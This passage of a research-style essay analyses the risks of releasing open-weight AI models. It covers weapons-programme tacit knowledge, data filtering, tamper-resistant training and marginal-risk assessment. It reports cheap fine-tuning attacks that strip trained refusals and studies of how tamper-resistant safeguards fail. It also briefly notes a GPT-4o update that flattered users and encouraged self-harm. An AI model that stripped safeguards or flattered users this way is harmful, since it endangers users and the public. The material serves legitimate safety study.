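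Compression reduces the storage and memory a model needs. WizardLM-2's 141 billion weights take up about 282 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* repository on Hugging Face offers versions that store each weight in roughly 2 to 8 bits. At 2 bits, the model would lose some quality but need only about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Compression also changes the file's contents, so a host that looks for exact duplicates of a banned model won't recognise the compressed version.

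Fine-tuning a model produces descendants with slightly different weights and most of the original's abilities. Some are complete models that work without the original. Others are small add-on files that work only with the original, so their users have a reason to keep it available. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of these descend from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. The total number of descendants must be much larger, since most people fine-tune models for ordinary purposes.

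People also merge models. The simplest way is to average the weights of two models descended from the same original. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in the other, it becomes 0.3 in an equal merge. The merged model contains neither parent's exact weights but can often do much of what each parent could. Anyone who ordered a recall would have to decide whether it covered a merge in which the banned model counted for only a tenth of the average.

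Some people preserve deleted models systematically. 404 Media found that after Civitai deleted about 5,000 models for generating images of real people, made without those people's consent, users re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. The users gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" and built a website to help others find them.

### What withdrawal still achieves

Withdrawing a model mainly makes it less convenient to get. People had downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's page over 6 million times in a month. When Runway deleted the page, programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until someone changed a line of code. Some casual users must have given up or moved to a newer model, but it is hard to know how many. The download figures are a poor guide because one busy server can fetch the same model many times.

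A developer that withdraws a model also stops supporting it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that fixes for open weights reach only the users who adopt them, and after a withdrawal there may be no fix to adopt. A developer worried about a flaw might therefore do more good by publishing a better replacement than by deleting the old model, provided users also want the flaw gone. People who value a model because it will produce forbidden images have no reason to switch.

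Competition from newer models may reduce a withdrawn model's use more than the withdrawal does. In 2024 the makers of WizardLM-2 described it as only slightly behind a November 2023 version of GPT-4. By 2026 anyone could download far stronger models, such as GLM-5.2, so people had less reason to seek out WizardLM-2. But a model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after better ones appear.

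A developer can also use a withdrawal to warn hosts and businesses to stop using something, but only if the developer explains the reason. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken down MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues argue that such vague explanations probably contributed to continued use, because researchers could not tell that anything was wrong. Runway's phrase "planned deprecation" was similarly vague. When IEEE Spectrum's contributors asked Civitai about Stable Diffusion 1.5, Civitai replied that it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if it saw evidence of misuse. That answer would have been harder to give if Runway had made a plain statement about the training data.

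Hosts sometimes respond when a company makes a specific claim. According to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread, Stability AI had once asked Hugging Face to take down the same model, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page, asked both companies to explain themselves in public, and closed the matter when Stability AI dropped the request.

Removing everything also makes research harder. Peng and colleagues cite a warning by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who study the images used to train AI, that when a dataset disappears, nobody can examine what the systems trained on it learned. Researchers also can't examine a withdrawn model that businesses still run. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping an archived copy for approved researchers, although LLaMA's leak in its first week shows the risk of letting them download the weights.

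Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues and accepts these limits. Under that framework, a developer that discovers an unacceptable risk before release should suspend the release, but one that discovers it afterwards has to rely on hosting platforms, users and society's other defences.

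## When possessing information is not enough to use it

Even if every copy of a file survives, it can do harm only if someone who has it can use it. The second premise of the argument for restraint is that having the released material gives people that ability. The best historical evidence against this premise comes from weapons programmes, several of which had detailed written instructions and still needed years to make anything work.

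Sociologists explain this by separating explicit from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions from the University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store, copy and send. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. People acquire it by practice or by working beside someone who has it.

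### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to what many people believe. In their view, building one takes tacit skill as well as textbook physics. The physics will survive almost anything, but the skill is lost when the people who have it die. If designers stopped work for perhaps two generations and trained no successors, a later government would still have the old diagrams but would have to repeat much of the original invention.

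The article's evidence begins with Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), which reprints the article. Much of the extra work was practical engineering that the physicists had expected to be easy.

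Later nuclear weapons programmes started with far more information than the American one but were no faster. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop it. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and it needed five years. Pakistan reportedly received a detailed Chinese design and still took several years to master it.

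MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer simulations could not replace the judgement they had gained from years of tests. Some of them were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress how much the tests taught them. But the few who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered.

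The comparison between countries has a serious weakness, which MacKenzie acknowledges. Each country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The other countries' first tests also all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to learn without a teacher. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had.

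A government that wanted to rebuild the bomb would also have advantages over the original designers. It would know that the task was possible, and it could recruit people with related skills from nuclear power stations and the conventional arms industry. It might settle for a crude weapon, whereas nearly every earlier programme had aimed at a sophisticated arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted in an August 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Uninvention in their sense would make rebuilding slower and easier to detect, but not impossible.

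### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The experiment tested how far a newcomer could get with open information. The "Nth country" in its name meant whichever country would get the bomb next. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

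Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that the laboratory let them communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They finished their draft report in December 1966, and a "hypothetical test" of the design followed in April 1967. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran designer at the laboratory, later told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

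This is good evidence that capable physicists can produce a workable design without help from anyone who has built a bomb, but weaker evidence about what other people could do. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. The three could also use Livermore's computers.

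Nobody built the weapon, so the experiment did not test the manufacturing work in which MacKenzie and Spinardi found many of the difficulties. The report only estimated the cost of production, at about $60 million for plants to make the plutonium, then about $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff. With no explosion to measure, Livermore had only its own experts' assessment that the design would work.

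The experiment and the history of the weapons programmes are compatible. Good physicists could work out a design from published physics, but a country with the design would still need the materials and many people who knew how to work with them.

### Relearning how to make FOGBANK

The American government has had trouble remaking FOGBANK, the code name for a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads. It made FOGBANK in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the factory, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more FOGBANK. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

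The NNSA built a new factory but discovered problems with the final batches in March 2007. An emergency effort to fix them failed, and the first refurbished warhead was finished a year late. The problems cost $69 million, a third of which was spent developing a substitute material.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe for FOGBANK. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new factory for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but that losing experienced staff had made them worse.

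FOGBANK is only partly a case of lost tacit knowledge. Better records might have preserved some of what the agency had to relearn, so part of the loss was probably explicit knowledge that nobody had written down. GAO also blamed poor management, and noted that the new factory's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The agency relearned the process, and by spring 2008 it was producing FOGBANK that it considered at least as good as the original. Losing experienced staff only delayed an organisation that had plenty of money and a surviving pilot plant.

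### Weapons programmes with full instructions

Biological weapons programmes have also struggled to use information they possessed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes how a Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons for other Soviet facilities to produce. Those facilities received extensive protocols and samples, but their staff could not make the weapons until the original designers came to help. The facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan took five years to produce the anthrax weapon. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

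Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no single person can have all the tacit knowledge such a programme needs. Individuals have skills they may not be aware of. A team can also know how to do things that none of its members could do alone, and this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Such knowledge is particularly hard to build up in secret programmes, because precautions against detection also hinder learning.

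These examples concern industrial-scale production by states. A small group that wanted to do less damage could skip some of the stages, though it would also have far fewer skilled people. And the Soviet plant did eventually succeed, as the Soviet and British bomb programmes had.

### What it takes to run a large open model

Someone who downloads a model's weights has an advantage over someone who receives only technical documents, because the developer has already done the most difficult work. Training a leading model takes engineering skill that published papers do not fully convey, but running one takes much less skill.

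Running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), and the download is about 1.56 terabytes. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take at least 20 of them. Few individuals own close to that many.

But they can rent it. At $3 an hour per chip, a made-up but plausible price, 24 chips cost $72 an hour. People who don't want to set up the model themselves can pay a company that already runs it, as they could with GLM-5.2 a day after its weights appeared. Renting gives governments some control, because the company can check who its customers are and cut them off. That control doesn't extend to people who can run a model at home, and smaller models with similar abilities will let more people do that.

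In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of developers learning to get the same performance from less computing power. More actors can afford to develop a given capability (the access effect), and the developers with the most computing power can reach higher capabilities than before (the performance effect).

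Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today, and the cost halves every year. In five years it will be about $3 million, which many companies and universities could afford. A developer that still spends $100 million will then get a model that would cost $3.2 billion to train today, so the leading developers stay ahead even as their old capabilities spread.

How much protection this lead gives depends on the harm. In cybersecurity, a defender with a stronger model may find and fix a flaw before an attacker with a weaker one can exploit it. But someone who wants help making a weapon only needs a model that is good enough, so the lead mainly gives others time to prepare.

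### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

A beginner today can ask an AI model about every step, which the Soviet scientists could not do with Fuchs's documents. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects such models to "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that the barrier can fail even without AI, but not how often it does, since people who try and fail rarely become well known. Skill in chemistry may also be easier to pick up alone than skill in biology.

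Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that beginners cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect instructions are still only explicit knowledge.

Researchers tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology tasks with either AI models or only the internet. According to *Bio hazards*, four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group. The models often gave plausible but wrong answers, and people who relied on them heavily did no better than those who used them sparingly. Both groups found YouTube the most useful resource.

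The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), is slightly less reassuring. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped at all. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

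AI helps novices much more when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Together the two studies suggest that the models of 2025 were good at supplying explicit knowledge but much worse at teaching people to work with their hands. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the laboratory result is a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI now.

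### Barriers that last and barriers that delay

The need for government-controlled materials is the most durable barrier. A model cannot supply plutonium, and a country that wants to make it needs large plants that other countries have a good chance of noticing. Some weapons should also continue to require a large skilled organisation, though AI may reduce the number of people needed. Computing power and individual skill are weaker barriers, because people can rent computers and gradually acquire skills. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them.

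The second premise is therefore much stronger for some harms than for others. A model can carry out much of a cyberattack or fraud itself, so almost anyone who can run it can use it for either. Someone making a weapon that requires a laboratory or factory needs more than the model.

But a barrier that only delays misuse gives a developer limited reassurance about a permanent release, because some people who cannot misuse the model today will be able to later. Someone who cannot afford to run Kimi K3 in 2026 can keep the file and wait. If the cost of running it halves every two years, the $72 an hour in the example above will fall to $2.25 in ten years.

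## Safeguards after the weights are released

A dangerous model may refuse to help even someone with the skill and equipment to run it. The third premise of the argument for restraint is that such obstacles don't last, because the releaser cannot control later use. Researchers have challenged this premise by trying to build safeguards into the weights so deeply that nobody can easily remove them.

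### What a provider gives up

After launching a hosted model, a provider can monitor its use, investigate abuse, cut off users, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all these controls over that copy.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
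| Monitoring | The provider can examine requests and investigate abuse | The developer cannot see what the holder does |
| Filters | The provider screens requests and answers on its own servers | The holder decides whether to run a filter |
| Bans and identity checks | The provider can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Updates | One change reaches every user | A change reaches only people who install it |
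| Shutdown | The provider can switch the model off | Only the holder can delete the copy |
| Licence terms | The provider can enforce them by ending access | The developer has to find the user and go to court |
| Trained refusals | The provider can restore or strengthen them | They last until someone trains them out |

A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers can apply most of these controls to its own service, but a customer it bans can go to a competitor or rent chips and run the model itself. Developers can also publish a filter alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as trivial to disable but still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

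In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to replace their copies.

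A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so a corrected version reaches only people who choose to install it. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version has to repeat that work on the new one, and people who were exploiting the flaw can learn from the announcement of a fix which version to keep.

Modification also limits what testing before release can establish. Toh and Jain note that a safety evaluation covers only the model the developer tested. Modified versions of that model might fail the same evaluation, but nobody is required to run it on them.

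### Why trained refusals do not last

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so others can remove the refusals cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed them from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because many providers let customers fine-tune hosted models too. Researchers compromised a hosted OpenAI model's safeguards this way for less than $0.20. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats hosting as a guarantee of safety, and Casper and colleagues add that providers still cannot reliably detect customers who disguise harmful training examples. But a provider that discovers the misuse later can still delete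 the altered model and close the account.

### Training against tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method for making safeguards survive attempts to train them out. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. A simulated attacker retrains the model to recover the hazardous knowledge, and the researchers use the result to adjust the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. They repeat this many times with different attacks.

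In simplified form, the training minimises *a* × *H*(attack(*w*)) + *b* × *D*(*w*), where *w* is the model's weights. *H* is the hazardous ability that remains after a simulated attack, averaged over many attacks. *D* is the damage to ordinary abilities, and *a* and *b* set the balance between the two terms. The second term is needed because a model with random weights would resist every attack but be useless.

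Earlier safeguards failed after a few training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might train for 500 steps but would not spend a large fraction of the original training cost.

Others soon found that such results were too optimistic. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined several supposedly durable safeguards and warned against relying on them. TAR struggled against further attacks and also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other teams do the attacking, even the best defences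 last only several hundred steps. (The gap is smaller than it looks, since one step can use a dozen or more examples.)

The inventor of a safeguard chooses which attacks to test it against, so surviving 26 of them is weak evidence that it will survive the next one. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, because researchers use different attacks and measures. It offers a common set of nine attacks, which its creators ran on 21 open-weight models. Tse and colleagues report that methods for erasing knowledge from a finished model have also tended to fall short, hiding hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and that even a little unrelated training can bring it back.

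### Deep Ignorance

Knowledge can't be recovered from a model that never learned it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

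Their filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, then used a small AI classifier to decide which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage.

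To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge that overlaps with what a weapon maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard set, against 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options together. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

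The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles did not weaken the filter's effect, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them, and did well on 1,000 questions that came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information for the model, a person could use the same tool without the model. Still, a model might explain a paper that its user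 could not follow. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model with no knowledge of a field would also be worse at searching for the right paper, as human novices are, but they knew of no direct test in large models.

Filtering may also work only for facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

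These were small models with modest abilities, and the researchers had not trained them to hold conversations. It is hard to know how well the result carries over to a model hundreds of times larger.

### Filtering results from 2026

Filtering training data seems to suppress knowledge more effectively as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as poorly as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had the same effect as reducing computing power only about 30-fold.

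The factor of 7,000 measures how slowly a model learns a subject from text that mostly leaves it out. It doesn't measure how hard the filter is to undo, because an attacker would supply the missing text. In Rathi and Radford's own attacks, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text to recover the knowledge as a model treated with a leading method for erasing it. That is a real improvement, but the erasure method is a very weak safeguard.

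In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. The filter again had more effect on larger models. But further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for less than $80 of chip time, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

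The same paper estimates that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. For the protein models, the cost of recovery rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones, although 3 billion parameters is far fewer than the trillions in the largest open models.

All these filters depend on correctly labelling what is dangerous. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that dependence by concentrating what a model learns about a subject in a particular set of weights, which the developer can then delete. When some labels were wrong, this method removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with less damage to its other knowledge than filtering caused. A developer could also keep the full model for trusted users and publish only the version without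 those weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI expected others to modify gpt-oss, so it made its own malicious version first. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it. The team removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined a skilled attacker with at least $1 million of computing power who could retrain the model but not build a comparable one from scratch.

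They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. In biology, they also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally stronger than other open-weight models, but on most tests one of them came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. When the team asked the models to break into simulated computer networks, none succeeded without hints.

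OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field. OpenAI decided to release the model partly because of these results.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but it also ran tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, in which the modified model did about as well as o3. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, because the team did not retrain the other models. But the tests may have understated the danger in other ways, since the training data were limited and the team did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

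OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss had little visible effect. It roughly halved several sets of biology-related data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. This need not contradict Deep Ignorance, since a model can still learn plenty from the remaining half.

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. But the tests measured only what OpenAI could get out of the model in the summer of 2025, and others can try again with later methods.

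### Weights that run only on approved chips

A developer might keep some control by tying the weights to particular hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which chips would encrypt the weights during training and only authorised chips could decrypt and run them. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) suggests using similar technology for licensing, so that a customer could not move weights from one device to another.

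*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) reports that researchers recovered information about an early locking scheme's secret key by studying the locked model, without reading the key itself. If anyone extracts a usable copy of a locked model, that copy will run on any suitable hardware. Even a lock that prevents copying may let someone ask the model harmful questions on an authorised device.

Casper and colleagues expect hardware locks to help only in niche applications, partly because the locks require specialised equipment. A developer could instead publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. But that technique can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3. With either approach, the developer could later withdraw its permission, so users would lose the permanence that many of them value in open weights.

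### Unlimited time and no updates

A safeguard built into published weights has to hold for as long as the model could do harm, because the developer can't improve it in copies people have already downloaded, as it could on a hosted model. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone finds an easy way to break the safeguard, the chance that it lasts ten years is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%.

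The safeguard also has to withstand the most capable person who attacks it, because that person can upload the modified model for everyone else. Novices can then use it without having to modify anything themselves.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should state before testing what kind of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's money and time. The attacks on the Deep Ignorance models took about 17 hours on two chips, but a real attacker could keep trying for years. Zhang also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

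A safeguard does not have to be unbreakable to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that an attacker who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost could instead train a model without any safeguards. Breaking the safeguard therefore only has to cost more than getting the same ability another way. But the other ways also get cheaper, so a safeguard may pass this test only because the ability is easy to get elsewhere, in which case the safeguard is unnecessary.

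Existing safeguards fall far short of that standard for the largest models. The computing cost of undoing the Deep Ignorance filter is less than a ten-thousandth of the budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker. Data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. But once someone has collected it, others can copy it, and the documents a developer filters out would be an excellent starting point, though O'Brien and colleagues did not publish theirs. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that AI models can do some of the engineering of breaking a safeguard, so attacks on models already released should get cheaper as AI improves.

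Filtering is still the best partial answer to the third premise, because the developer decides before release what the model will know instead of trying to control how people use it afterwards. It should work best for specialised facts that are hard to find elsewhere. It is less promising in cybersecurity, where much of the knowledge needed to attack a system is also needed to defend it.

How long a safeguard needs to last depends on the harm. A safeguard that lasts two years might be enough for a model that can find flaws in today's software, if the software's owners fix them in the meantime, but not for one that can help someone make a pathogen.

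## How much risk one more release adds

An attacker who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model gains little if the same help is available elsewhere. The fourth premise of the argument for restraint is that a release adds to what is already available. A release's marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it, all else being equal. Specialists call the world without the release the baseline, and much of the disagreement about marginal risk comes from using different baselines.

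### Six steps applied to finding software flaws

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. One of the threats they worked through was the use of AI to search for software flaws automatically. Their answers date from February 2024:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or state-backed teams might use a model to find flaws they could exploit.
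2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. An attacker also needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders could run the same tools first and repair what they found. Many also layered their defences, so that one flaw would not expose everything, and paid outsiders to report flaws.
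4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. They also doubted that providers of closed models could reliably spot this misuse, since a criminal looking for flaws behaves much like a security engineer.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer to test more code, and defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did.
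6. **State the uncertainties.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and pay to use them, and that stronger models would not dramatically favour attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People had made these with Photoshop for years, but now anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others could use the result without technical skill. Defenders had no good way to stop this, since many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. Nobody could recall the weights in either case, so permanence cannot explain the difference.

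The answer about software flaws is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' security analyses, which probably miss most of what people do with downloaded weights. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. A developer that released a model in 2024 because the marginal risk looked low could not have withdrawn it when the evidence changed. The models of 2024 were probably too weak for this to matter much.

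Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier misuse studies against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six had not established that open models increased the risk of misuse, but this did not show that the risk was small.

### The case for counting only what a release adds

Governments and companies took up the idea quickly. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American government agency, used it in a report to the president on open weights. According to the report's *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already released. NTIA included the last condition because weights are hard to "un-release", so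 restrictions work best on models that have not yet been released.

Most companies and organisations that commented on NTIA's plans supported this approach. They included Meta, which publishes open-weight models, but also the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which worries about biological weapons. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" in its favour. The 2026 edition calls it "one approach" and adds a warning about successive releases.

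The best argument for the approach is that withholding something already available gives up its benefits without preventing any harm. A new model might be no better at anything dangerous than three models people can already download, but much better at Swahili. Withholding it would deprive Swahili speakers of a useful tool, while an attacker would use one of the other three. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter lists wider drawbacks of restricting weights, including slower safety research and the loss of investment and talent to more permissive countries. It adds that if those countries keep releasing comparable models, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

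Tse and colleagues apply the same reasoning to how much testing a model needs. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models, and a simplified evaluation for one well below them.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. But a developer can give two models the same test, as OpenAI did when it compared its deliberately misused gpt-oss with other models.

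NTIA did not think the existence of unsafe systems made it wise to release another equally unsafe one. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction may arrive only after the release.

### When another model is a real substitute

In the Swahili example, the attacker loses nothing by using another model. In practice, the other model may be weaker, more expensive or monitored, and then the release does add risk.

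Casper and colleagues cite research that puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An open model that closed this gap would add risk even if a hosted model already had the same abilities, because the hosted model's provider can watch for misuse and ban people. The added risk depends on how well the provider does this, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. More people can afford to run a model that needs only a laptop than an equally capable one that needs 20 data-centre chips, so releasing the smaller model could add risk without adding any new ability.

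Williams and colleagues argue that one model can fully substitute for another only if an attacker knows about the substitute, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both. They doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to, since models have different strengths. A famous company's release might therefore help people who had never heard of an obscure model with the same abilities. Accidental harm doesn't depend on whether an attacker has a substitute. If two models give dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the total number of people who use either.

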